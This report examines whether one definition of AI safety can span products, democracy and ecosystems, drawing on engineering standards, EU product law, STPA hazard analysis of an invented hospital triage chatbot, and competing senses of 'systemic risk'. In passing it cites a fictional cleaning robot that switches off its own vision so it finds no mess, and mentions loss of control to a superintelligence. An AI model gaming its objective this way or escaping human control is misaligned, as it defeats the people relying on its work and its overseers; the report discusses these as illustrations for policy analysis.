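# Whether one definition of AI safety can cover applications, democracy and ecosystems

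## The dispute over what "AI safety" covers

AI safety is a field of research and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments all use the term but disagree about which harms it covers. Some mean that a single product works without hurting its users. Others mean preventing catastrophe, up to human extinction. A third group wants the term to cover damage to elections, courts, rivers and the climate.

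In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from February 2025, Roel Dobbe (2025) defined safety very broadly. He wrote that it seemed to be in serious danger both in the direct sense of making sure that AI applications are safe and in the indirect sense of protecting democratic institutions and the planet's living things from what he called "system risks". Dobbe, a senior assistant professor at Delft University of Technology with a background in control engineering and computer science, studies algorithms in energy systems, public administration and health care. He was responding to the first full International AI Safety Report, a survey of nearly 300 pages by 96 experts that had come out the week before. His main complaint was that the report treated safety as a property of AI models, whereas safety engineers treat it as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines.

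Dobbe offers the sentence as an alarm, not as a definition, so it would be easy to read too much into it. It closes a page about fossil-fuelled data centres, inequality and tech billionaires meddling in elections. The words "directly" and "indirectly" don't explain how the sentence's two halves connect. A faulty medical app and a weakened parliament are both bad, but whether the same field should deal with both is a separate question, and discussing it requires a few terms with fixed meanings.

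### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone or something that matters, such as an injury, damage or a loss of rights. Engineers usually use the word more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, limits harm to injury or damage to health, property or the environment. That definition covers a poisoned river but not a rigged election. This report uses the wider sense because the narrower one would exclude harms to democracy before anyone had argued about whether they belong.

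The range of harms that safety engineers consider is also widening. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an advanced AI is safe, adds "increasingly some psychological harm" to physical and environmental harm. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked fellow safety engineers whether their discipline could realistically cover moral, social and economic harms as well.

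A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on another company's language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The application is the product customers use, which combines the model with the pharmacy's instructions, a chat window and perhaps a filter that blocks certain topics. The wider system of use also includes the parent who asks a question, the pharmacist who may or may not check the answer, the leaflet in the box and the rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

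The hazard here is a chatbot that quotes an adult dose without asking who the medicine is for, and the harm is a child who falls ill. The size of the risk depends on everything that happens between the two. If the chatbot makes this mistake once in 10,000 conversations, a pharmacist at the counter who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes cuts the risk to a tenth, without any change to the model.

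The word "system" causes confusion in this literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models together with other components, such as a chat interface. In the pharmacy example, this covers the application but not the parent or the pharmacist. Dobbe, responding to the report's first edition, had objected to much the same definition. Calling the product an "application" and reserving "system" for the arrangement around it avoids this confusion.

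### How the scope of the term has moved

The fear of losing control of machines is older than the term "AI safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more efficient. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the start of AI safety proper to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about highly capable AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In their best-known scenario, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, pursues a goal its makers specified badly. The scope of AI safety was narrow at this stage, covering one kind of outcome from a kind of machine that did not exist.

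In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a different history, in which the field grows out of ordinary engineering. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. But "robust" was one of their search terms, so papers on robustness were bound to turn up, and they acknowledge leaving out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction took place. Still, they show that a large body of work on the safety of AI does not depend on extinction scenarios.

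Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, moved the subject from superintelligence to an office. Their running example was a fictional cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that gets the job done faster.
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean.
- It throws away a stray phone, because it can't ask people about every object.
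- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

These are all accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They thought that arguments about superintelligent agents were unnecessary for studying accidents and could lead to imprecise speculation. That widened the scope to include robots with limited intelligence. They also narrowed the scope by treating privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy as separate topics, though they strongly supported work on them. Their definition excludes a fraudster's use of a perfectly obedient model, as well as a data centre that drains a river while running exactly as its owners planned.

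Dobbe had already examined this boundary with Inioluwa Deborah Raji. Their paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches each of three of the five problems defined in 2016 to a real deployment and examines what the definitions missed. Those definitions sort problems by where the technical design process went wrong, which makes failures outside that process hard to see.

Governments took up the term in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that "AI safety" was not an established term. It urged the government to define it broadly enough to include discrimination by software that screens job applications. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* defined the term broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, but gave the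 summit two topics, misuse and loss of control.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One paragraph lists matters that need attention, including safety, human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. The next turns to the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. This could mean either that frontier risks are one part of a broad subject called safety, or that fairness and privacy are separate from safety. That ambiguity may be why so many governments could agree to the text. The declaration mentions biodiversity and climate only as causes that AI might help. It does not use the word "democracy", although participants in a roundtable at the summit concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential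 threat to democracy", according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023).

Shortly afterwards, a UK parliamentary committee chair asked Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, whether he had a definition of safety that governed the event. Clifford began his answer by proposing to "zoom out, for a second".

Official usage has mostly narrowed since then. The first International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. They kept a chapter on systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Yet their glossary describes a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm "through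 malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and AI can displace workers without either. One could reply that the glossary defines a property of a product, not the name of a field, but its definition is still narrower than the sense of "safety" in the report's title.

In 2025 the British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime, a change that *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) treats as a plain admission of what such bodies really do. The new term is hardly clearer, since "AI security" can mean protecting AI from hackers or protecting a nation from AI, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. By contrast, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety is, and should be, about harms that already fall hardest on marginalised communities. In September 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a guide to the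 factions, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

### Why the question is more than verbal

The dispute over what counts as AI safety has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments invite as experts when they want advice on "safety". A scholar of elections whose work falls outside those boundaries may never be invited. The definition also affects funding and record-keeping, since funders and analysts need some rule for what to include. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that used language models to sort research papers, acknowledges that its definitions affected its results. They place most work on social bias in language models under "AI ethics", so the finding that research on race counts as ethics partly follows from the definitions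 themselves.

### Four tests for a definition

No standards body has set out what a definition of AI safety must achieve. The four tests here are this report's own, and someone with other purposes might choose different ones.

A definition should be consistent, meaning that it never classes the same thing as both safe and unsafe on the same facts. Wang compares two American documents that make this difficult. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety matter. SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. This is not a contradiction while each document keeps its own meaning of safety, but it becomes one when a single definition covers both and must still give one verdict. The pharmacy's chatbot might be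 safe for customers while the data centre behind it dries out a wetland, so a definition that covers both has to specify what the chatbot is safe for.

A definition of AI safety should also give a reason why its items belong together, beyond the fact that people dislike all of them. Electropedia's *safety* entry, from the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, has a note that the word's meaning shifts gradually in "product safety" and completely in "functional safety" or "safety belt". "AI safety" could be a compound of that kind, in which application safety and the defence of democracy share little besides the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their broad definition on harm from AI, the obvious common factor, but a shared cause doesn't always make a field. Electrical safety, for example, deals with shocks and fires but has never dealt with television's effects on elections,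 though television runs on electricity.

Determinacy is harder to achieve. A determinate definition specifies what threshold applies and who judges whether a case meets it. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on society's current values. This makes society the judge but doesn't specify who speaks for it. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for the pharmacy, but it is much less obvious how much weakening of a parliament is acceptable, and a parliament that decided this would be judging its own case. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is vague enough for nearly everyone to accept, from a conception, which is one detailed way of filling it in. Most people accept the concept of justice but disagree about conceptions of it. A definition of AI safety that gives only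 the concept will win wide agreement but won't be determinate.

The last test of a definition is whether someone can act on it. "AI is safe when it harms nobody" fails this test because every product carries some risk, even though the definition is consistent, has a unifying idea and sets a clear threshold of zero harm. ISO/IEC advise drafters to replace "safe" with the intended objective wherever they can, for example by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". An engineer can test a floor for slipping. A definition of AI safety that covers democracy and ecosystems needs objectives about as plain as that, and people with the power to pursue them.

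## Safety in engineering, from the product to the system around it

Engineers defined safety long before anyone applied the word to AI. ISO/IEC (1990) defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" in the first edition of its guide for standards writers. The 2014 edition refers to tolerable risk instead, but ISO/IEC treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. A note to the 1990 definition mentioned risks to people and property, and by 1999 the guide's scope also included the environment.

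In engineering, a ladder is safe when the risk of a fall is low enough to tolerate, even though people sometimes fall off good ladders. Somebody therefore has to decide how low is low enough. Many people take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding.

William Lowrance built his book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) around the idea that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. In *Public safety*, an editorial for the magazine *Physics Today*, Davis (1976) praised the book and wrote that scientists and engineers "can only measure or estimate risk". The public or its representatives then decide whether to accept it. Davis thought that policymakers could not yet make an intelligent decision about nuclear power, because nobody had completed the analyses of coal and other energy sources needed for comparison.

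On this view, a risk is acceptable only relative to the alternatives and the benefits. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that people should weigh a technology's risks together with its benefits, and consider the views of everyone exposed before calling those risks acceptable. In its glossary entry on safety in energy storage systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission (the "IEC" in ISO/IEC) similarly advises defining intolerable risk "case by case".

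ISO/IEC turn the definition into a procedure. The designer works out who will use the product, including children and other vulnerable people, and how they will use and misuse it. They then identify the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal and estimate the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the designer reduces it and checks again. To reduce a risk, they first change the design, then add guards, and only then warn the user, because guards break and people ignore instructions. ISO/IEC also want the tolerable level of risk reviewed when new technology makes a safer product affordable.

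Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) applies the definition to AI almost unchanged, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" ties safety to a setting, which for Habli includes the other software, the doctors who may or may not notice a biased diagnosis, and a hospital that relies on AI because it is short of staff. Habli also asks "to whom" the risk is unacceptable, and "given what else".

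Habli counts more kinds of harm than ISO/IEC does. He wants AI safety to consider discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions, as well as the harms that safety engineers already deal with. But he credits the specialist methods that safety engineers have developed with controlling only physical and psychological harm. His definition can therefore include threats to democracy, but he does not show that these methods can control them.

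### How product law applies the definition

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) allows companies to sell consumers only "safe products". Under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions, a safe product carries no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Those risks must be "considered acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection" of consumers' health and safety. The regulation classifies any other product as dangerous.

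The phrase "considered acceptable" leaves open who decides what is acceptable. In practice, the manufacturer makes the first judgement, through a risk analysis it must complete before the product goes on sale. A product that meets a recognised European standard is presumed safe, but public authorities can still act against it if they find evidence that it is dangerous.

Foreseeable use includes more than intended use. ISO/IEC define intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, the way people generally use such products. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. If a hospital prints "for information only" under its chatbot, it can still predict that frightened people will do what the chatbot tells them.

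The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which decides who pays after an injury, is stricter about such labels. A warning is not enough to make a defective product safe. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. The directive counts software as a product and keeps manufacturers liable for harm when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, as many AI products can. The rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

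Both laws cover a narrow range of harms. The preamble to the European Union's regulation counts environmental risk only where it threatens consumers' health and safety, so a product that kills fish without endangering people could pass. The preamble does count mental health, and it repeats the World Health Organisation's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. A lawyer might argue that "social" covers much of civic life, but the binding articles refer only to consumers' health and safety.

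The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, so a parliament or a river could not. The drafters left other legal routes to compensation open, so the exclusion doesn't mean they thought discrimination harmless.

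European politicians still compare AI with ordinary goods. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing back separate liability rules for AI. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But a charger is an easy case, because it has one function and everyone agrees that an explosion is a harm.

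### A triage chatbot, with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to triage patients. They describe their symptoms, and it tells them whether they need care at once or can wait. European law on medical devices would probably govern such a product, since more specific rules take precedence over the General Product Safety Regulation. The definition of safety works the same way under either law. The numbers that follow are invented.

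*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that professional risk analysts often multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a number for its severity. Here, the event is that the chatbot tells someone with an emergency to wait, and the delay causes a lasting injury. We can score that injury at 100 on a scale where a day of minor illness scores 1.

Patients first use the chatbot at home. One conversation in 100 comes from someone with an emergency. The chatbot misses 2% of those emergencies, and a quarter of the missed patients suffer a lasting injury. The probability of injury per conversation is therefore 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.00005. Multiplying by 100 gives a risk of 0.005 points per conversation, or 500 points over a year of 100,000 conversations. This is below the hospital board's limit of 1,000 points a year, so the chatbot passes.

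The hospital then installs the same chatbot in its emergency waiting room, where one patient in ten has an emergency.

| Stated use | Emergencies a year | Missed by the chatbot (2%) | Share of missed patients injured | Injuries a year | Risk in points | Board's limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 4 | 5 | 500 | Pass |
| Waiting room, no nurse | 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 4 | 50 | 5,000 | Fail |
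| Waiting room, nurse sees everyone within 20 minutes | 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 50 | 4 | 400 | Pass |

The model and its error rate are identical in all three rows. Using the chatbot in the waiting room without a nurse carries five times the risk the board allows, but with a nurse the risk is slightly lower than in home use, even though the waiting room has ten times as many emergencies. In this example, we can't say whether the chatbot is safe without specifying how it is used.

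Whether an AI system counts as safe also depends on who sets the limit. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, list several things people could mean by a safe system: that it does no harm, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or merely has the potential to do less harm one day.

Home use fails if the limit is no harm, because five people a year suffer lasting injuries. Suppose the chatbot replaced a telephone line whose nurses missed only 1% of emergencies. The telephone line would score 250 points, so the chatbot does twice as much harm and also fails if the limit is the harm done by what it replaced. If it also persuades eight people a year to call an ambulance at night and so spares them a lasting injury, it passes the test of doing more good than harm. If a product only needs the potential to do less harm one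 day, almost any product could pass if its supplier promised an update.

The ISO/IEC guide allows for society's current values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and cost-effectiveness, but it does not rank them. A board worried about costs and a panel of former patients could easily draw different rules from this list, and both could claim to follow the guide.

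Before anyone sets a limit, someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Suppose the home chatbot also sends 5,000 people a year to the emergency department who have nothing urgent, and each loses a night's sleep there. A lost night's sleep is not an injury, so it may not count as a harm under ISO/IEC's definition. If the board decides to score each one at 0.2 points anyway, the total rises by 1,000 points to 1,500 and home use fails. This blurs Davis's division of labour, in which engineers measure and the public judges, because the engineers need a judgement about what matters before they can measure anything. Habli reaches a similar view by considering uncertainty. He calls risk a social construct because things like the quality of the training data and how people will really use a tool are hard to quantify.

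### Why a reliable part can be unsafe

The table illustrates Nancy Leveson's claim that safety emerges from a whole system and cannot be judged by inspecting one part. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this claim for decades, and Dobbe takes most of his case against the technical view of AI safety from her work.

Leveson's argument starts from a time when most accidents came from broken parts, and engineers could make a machine safer by making its parts more reliable. Software doesn't break in that sense. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts random hardware failures, such as a component damaged by radiation, with software failures, which come from the design and persist until someone changes the design. A program can do exactly what its developers specified and still cause an accident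 in a situation they didn't foresee.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, causing their sensors to give a brief false signal, and that the software registered this as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. The legs and the software each behaved as their designers expected, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

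Dobbe concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety in AI. An accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority more efficiently, so reliability isn't sufficient. Nor is it necessary, since airlines use weather models that are sometimes wrong, but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. The aviation example is stronger, because malicious use of facial recognition is intended harm, which by Habli's account safety engineers would classify as a security problem. The lander better supports the claim that reliability isn't sufficient, because nobody intended harm.

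Khlaaf makes a related complaint about "value alignment", the effort to build AI whose goals and behaviour match human values. She sees it as a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm that can follow even when the system does it. In her example, a self-driving car is required to get into the right lane for a turn. The car could do this and still run a cyclist off the road, so a separate safety rule forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply.

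Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the general point in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. Their main example is a fraudster who asks a language model for a persuasive email to a company's staff. The same text could serve an honest marketing campaign. The danger comes from the link the fraudster attaches and the list of recipients, neither of which is available to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters, though they allow a few exceptions.

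Work on models can still improve safety. If the triage chatbot missed 1% of emergencies instead of 2%, the risk in every row of the table would halve. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot station a nurse beside it, so the model may be the only thing the developer can improve. Some abilities, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, would be dangerous in so many settings that naming the setting adds little. The essay's title is right that nobody can call a model safe without knowing its use, but many model developers could accept that and keep working on their models.

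Dobbe goes further, arguing that safety goals make sense only at the level of the wider system, from which engineers can work back to requirements for the model. A general-purpose model has no particular wider system, so he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. In safety-critical settings he would often prefer a simpler model built for the job. He also doubts the value of relying on product safety standards, as the EU's AI Act does, because they concentrate on technical measures. That may be unfair to product law as written, since the General Product Safety Regulation requires attention to labelling, vulnerable users and other products nearby. But labels and technical standards don't cover conditions in the wider system, such as how many nurses a hospital keeps on shift.

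### Hazard analysis, step by step

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine gave the wrong instruction, gave an instruction at the wrong time, or gave none. She and John Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), and Dobbe has worked with colleagues on adapting the method to AI. The triage chatbot in the waiting room, with a nurse on duty, illustrates how the method works.

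The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the people involved refuse to accept. Two will do for the hospital:

- A patient dies or suffers a lasting injury.
- A patient's medical details reach someone who has no right to see them.

In the first step, the analyst also names the hazards that could lead to these losses. A patient with an emergency may wait longer than the condition allows, the waiting room may hold more people than the nurses can examine, or outsiders may be able to read the chatbot's records. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint on the whole system, for example that every patient with an emergency must reach a nurse in time.

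In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. Hospital managers set the number of nurses and approve the software, the supplier updates the model, and the chatbot gives each patient an urgency rating that a nurse can overrule. Information comes back when patients report symptoms, nurses report mistakes, and managers see waiting times and complaints.

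In the third step of STPA, analysts examine how each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. They check four standard ways an action can go wrong and turn each finding into a more specific constraint.

| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The chatbot does not alert a nurse when a patient reports chest pain | Any report of chest pain must alert a nurse, whatever the rating |
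| Given when it should not be | The chatbot tells a patient who is having a stroke to wait | A nurse must see every patient within 20 minutes |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The chatbot rates a patient only after 20 routine questions | Questions about emergencies must come first |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The chatbot stops asking about symptoms after the first rating, and the patient gets worse | The chatbot must question waiting patients again every ten minutes |

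The last step looks for reasons these things might happen, and a faulty model is only one of them. A man having a heart attack might type "indigestion". A nurse who has seen 300 correct ratings in a row might glance at the screen and not at the patient. The supplier might replace the underlying model overnight. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that AI applications often depend on models that other companies maintain, so the owner of a system may be unable to freeze the version it tested.

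Or the managers might decide after a quiet year that the chatbot is doing well, and cut the nurse's shift. That moves the hospital from the third row of the earlier table to the second, and injuries rise from 4 a year to 50, even though the software hasn't changed. A test of the model alone would find nothing wrong, but the analyst who drew the diagram would have listed the staffing decision among the control actions to examine.

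STPA does not produce probabilities or establish whether a system is safe enough. A hospital that applied every constraint in the table would still have some risk left. Someone would still have to judge whether that risk was acceptable, and people disagree about where to set the limit.

### Adding a democratic loss

Now suppose an elected council runs the hospital, and the analyst adds a third loss: residents can no longer decide, through their council, who gets treated first.

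The rest of the analysis works as before. The hazard is that the chatbot ranks patients by a rule that the council cannot inspect. An unsafe control action would be for the managers to accept an update that changes the ranking without telling the council. The constraint is that no such update goes live until the council has approved the new rule. In the fourth step, the analyst might find that the supplier treats its ranking rule as a trade secret, and the hospital could then insist on disclosure in the next contract. An ordinary test of the chatbot's accuracy would not have produced this useful advice.

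A successful STPA analysis that lists harm to democracy as a loss does not show that democracy belongs in AI safety, because the list of losses is an input to the method. Leveson and Thomas count as a loss anything of value that the stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, and their examples include a failed mission and a damaged reputation. The analyst could also have listed the supplier missing its sales target and derived a constraint from it, perhaps that the hospital must not publish its injury figures before the end of the quarter. STPA also does not determine which loss should take priority when two of them conflict, as the sales target and the patients' lives do here.

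The method does filter losses by whether someone in the hospital's diagram can control a hazard that leads to them. If the analyst had written "citizens lose faith in democracy", it would be hard to find such a hazard. The loss of the council's say over priorities stays in the analysis because the managers can act to prevent it. This helps meet the requirement that people can act on a definition, but it does not explain why injuries and weakened councils belong under one heading.

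The council's loss belongs on the analyst's list under Habli's definition of harm, but not under ISO/IEC's, because it involves no damage to health, property or the environment. The hospital example suggests that at least one established method can handle such a loss once it is listed. The acceptable-risk half of Habli's definition is harder to apply. The analyst would have to score a council's loss of control over its own waiting list on a scale where a lasting injury scores 100, and there is no obvious way to do that.

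### Where the system ends

One could object that if safety belongs to the whole system, the system has no boundary. The chatbot depends on its supplier, the supplier on data centres, the data centres on power stations, and the power stations on national politics. Everything would then be a safety matter, and the word "safety" would no longer distinguish anything. Some of Dobbe's own writing is open to this objection. He quotes Leveson's view that system safety includes political and social processes, the legal system and public sentiment, and he describes general-purpose AI as part of planetary infrastructures and supply chains.

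Safety engineers reply that systems have no natural boundaries, so the analyst must declare one that suits the purpose of the analysis. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around the parts that the designers have some control over. For the hospital, that would include the chatbot, the nurses, the staffing rules and the contract with the supplier. The power grid would be outside. The analysis would still cover how the hospital copes with a power cut, but someone else would analyse how to keep the grid running.

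Car makers already state an "operational design domain" for a self-driving car, meaning the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which it should behave properly. Khlaaf proposes the same for AI in general. The triage chatbot's domain might be limited to adults who write in English, with a nurse on duty. The hospital would not claim that the chatbot was safe outside those conditions. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its risks to be assessed feasibly. Habli adds that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid naming a purpose.

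Even a declared boundary may not hold for long. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose and setting. Lee and colleagues note that engineers writing safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power could rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of generative AI can rely on these much less, because they discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating their safety cases. For the hospital, a new version of the model would mean reviewing the analysis.

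The reply answers the objection that everything becomes a safety matter, at least within one analysis. A hazard counts if it could lead to a listed loss and someone inside the boundary can control it. For any given hospital, most of the world's problems don't meet both conditions.

But this gives a lot of power to whoever draws the system's boundary. The supplier could draw it around the software, report that the chatbot misses 2% of emergencies, and leave out the nurse's cancelled shift. Dobbe objected to the first International AI Safety Report's definition of a system partly for this reason, because it left out remedies such as training, working procedures and outright bans. If the boundary is explicit, critics can at least challenge it.

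Drawing a boundary around one hospital also doesn't determine what a field covers. Someone could define AI safety by its engineering methods, as the Engineering Conception does, and still not know whether the field includes the council's loss. The supplier, the hospital and the council could each run a competent STPA on the same chatbot with different boundaries and different lists of losses, and only the council would be likely to list the loss of its own authority.

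## What "systemic" adds to risk and safety

An analyst who studies only one hospital will not learn that 300 others have bought the same chatbot. If the supplier sends out a bad update, patients in all of them could wait too long on the same morning, with no neighbouring hospital free to take the overflow. Most people would call that a systemic risk, but writers on AI use "systemic" in at least four senses, and a case that is systemic in one sense often isn't in another. All of these senses differ from Leveson and Dobbe's "system safety", which applies to a single hospital as well as to a whole country.

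### The senses of the word

The most familiar sense of "systemic" comes from finance. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies defined systemic risk as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services and seriously hurt the wider economy. Losses can spread from one bank to the banks it owes money to, or many banks can lose money at once because they bought the same bad assets. A bank that nobody else depends on can fail without creating systemic risk.

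The European Union's 2024 AI Act ties systemic risk to the most powerful AI models. Under Article 3(65) (European Commission, *Article 3*), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models, such as the language model behind the pharmacy's chatbot, can do many different tasks. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU's market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers.

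The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic" for risks that come from wide use of AI. As Dobbe notes, the first edition associated these risks with "widespread deployment of general-purpose AI". Its list included market concentration and single points of failure. In the narrower 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues include two topics under systemic risks, the labour market and human autonomy. A mediocre model could create such risks if enough employers or schoolchildren used it.

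*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses "systemic safety" to mean work that protects the surroundings in which people use AI, such as using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help political leaders make better-informed decisions. The British government later funded research on "systemic AI safety" in much the same sense. This work can reduce risks of any sort. For example, a hospital that keeps a paper triage procedure will cope better with a bad update, a cyberattack or a power cut.

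Two other terms overlap with these. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse overlook how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. They called this a structural perspective. In one of their examples, AI makes it easier to find the nuclear forces that a country keeps hidden for retaliation, so its leaders may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even though the AI works properly and nobody is misusing it. Unlike systemic risk in finance, this risk doesn't require anything to fail. It doesn't require wide deployment either, since one rival navy's software could be enough.

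In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden catastrophe with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure software and economic disruption build up and interact until society can't absorb a shock it would once have survived. Accounts of "gradual disempowerment" describe a similar process, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions. Kasirzadeh's term describes a route to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Job losses, by contrast, can be systemic in the International AI Safety Report's sense even if they never lead to such a catastrophe.

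### Four cases under six senses

The verdicts in this table are readings of the definitions, and a lawyer could contest some of them.

| Sense | One hospital's chatbot fails | Every bank relies on the same faulty model | Millions of harmless answers shift opinion | One model helps one attacker cause mass death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | No | Yes | No, because nothing fails | No, unless institutions then bring each other down |
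| AI Act | No | Only if the risk is specific to the most advanced models | Possibly, on the same condition | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No, it is a malfunction | Yes, as a single point of failure | Probably, as a risk to human autonomy | No, it is malicious use |
| Systemic safety (protective work) | Little to protect outside the hospital | Yes, for example fallback plans at the banks | Yes, for example varied sources of news | Yes, for example early detection of epidemics |
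| Structural risk | Only if outside pressures, such as cost-cutting, explain it | Yes, if competition pushed every bank to one supplier | Yes | No, it is misuse |
| Accumulative risk | No | Only as one weakness among many | Yes, if it adds to a wider decline | No, it is sudden |

Finance and the AI Act classify the banks and the attacker in nearly opposite ways. A central banker would call the banks' shared faulty model a textbook systemic risk. Under the AI Act it usually wouldn't be one, because a model built only to score loans is not general-purpose, and a fault in an old, cheap chatbot does not stem from high-impact capabilities. The lone attacker counts as a systemic risk under the Act, although it is a stretch to say that one person's crime spreads across the value chain.

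The definitions nearly agree on only one case, the hospital's chatbot, which they don't classify as systemic. "Systemic risk" therefore can't be the idea that joins application safety to the larger harms.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The composition argument does connect them. Dobbe's point that checking the parts can't establish the safety of a system also applies to many complete systems together, even if each has its own nurse and its own safety case. A test of one application compares its risk with a limit and takes the rest of the world as given. The danger to society also depends on whether applications fail together and whether their small effects add up, which no test of a single application measures. Every application can therefore pass its test while the whole is unsafe.

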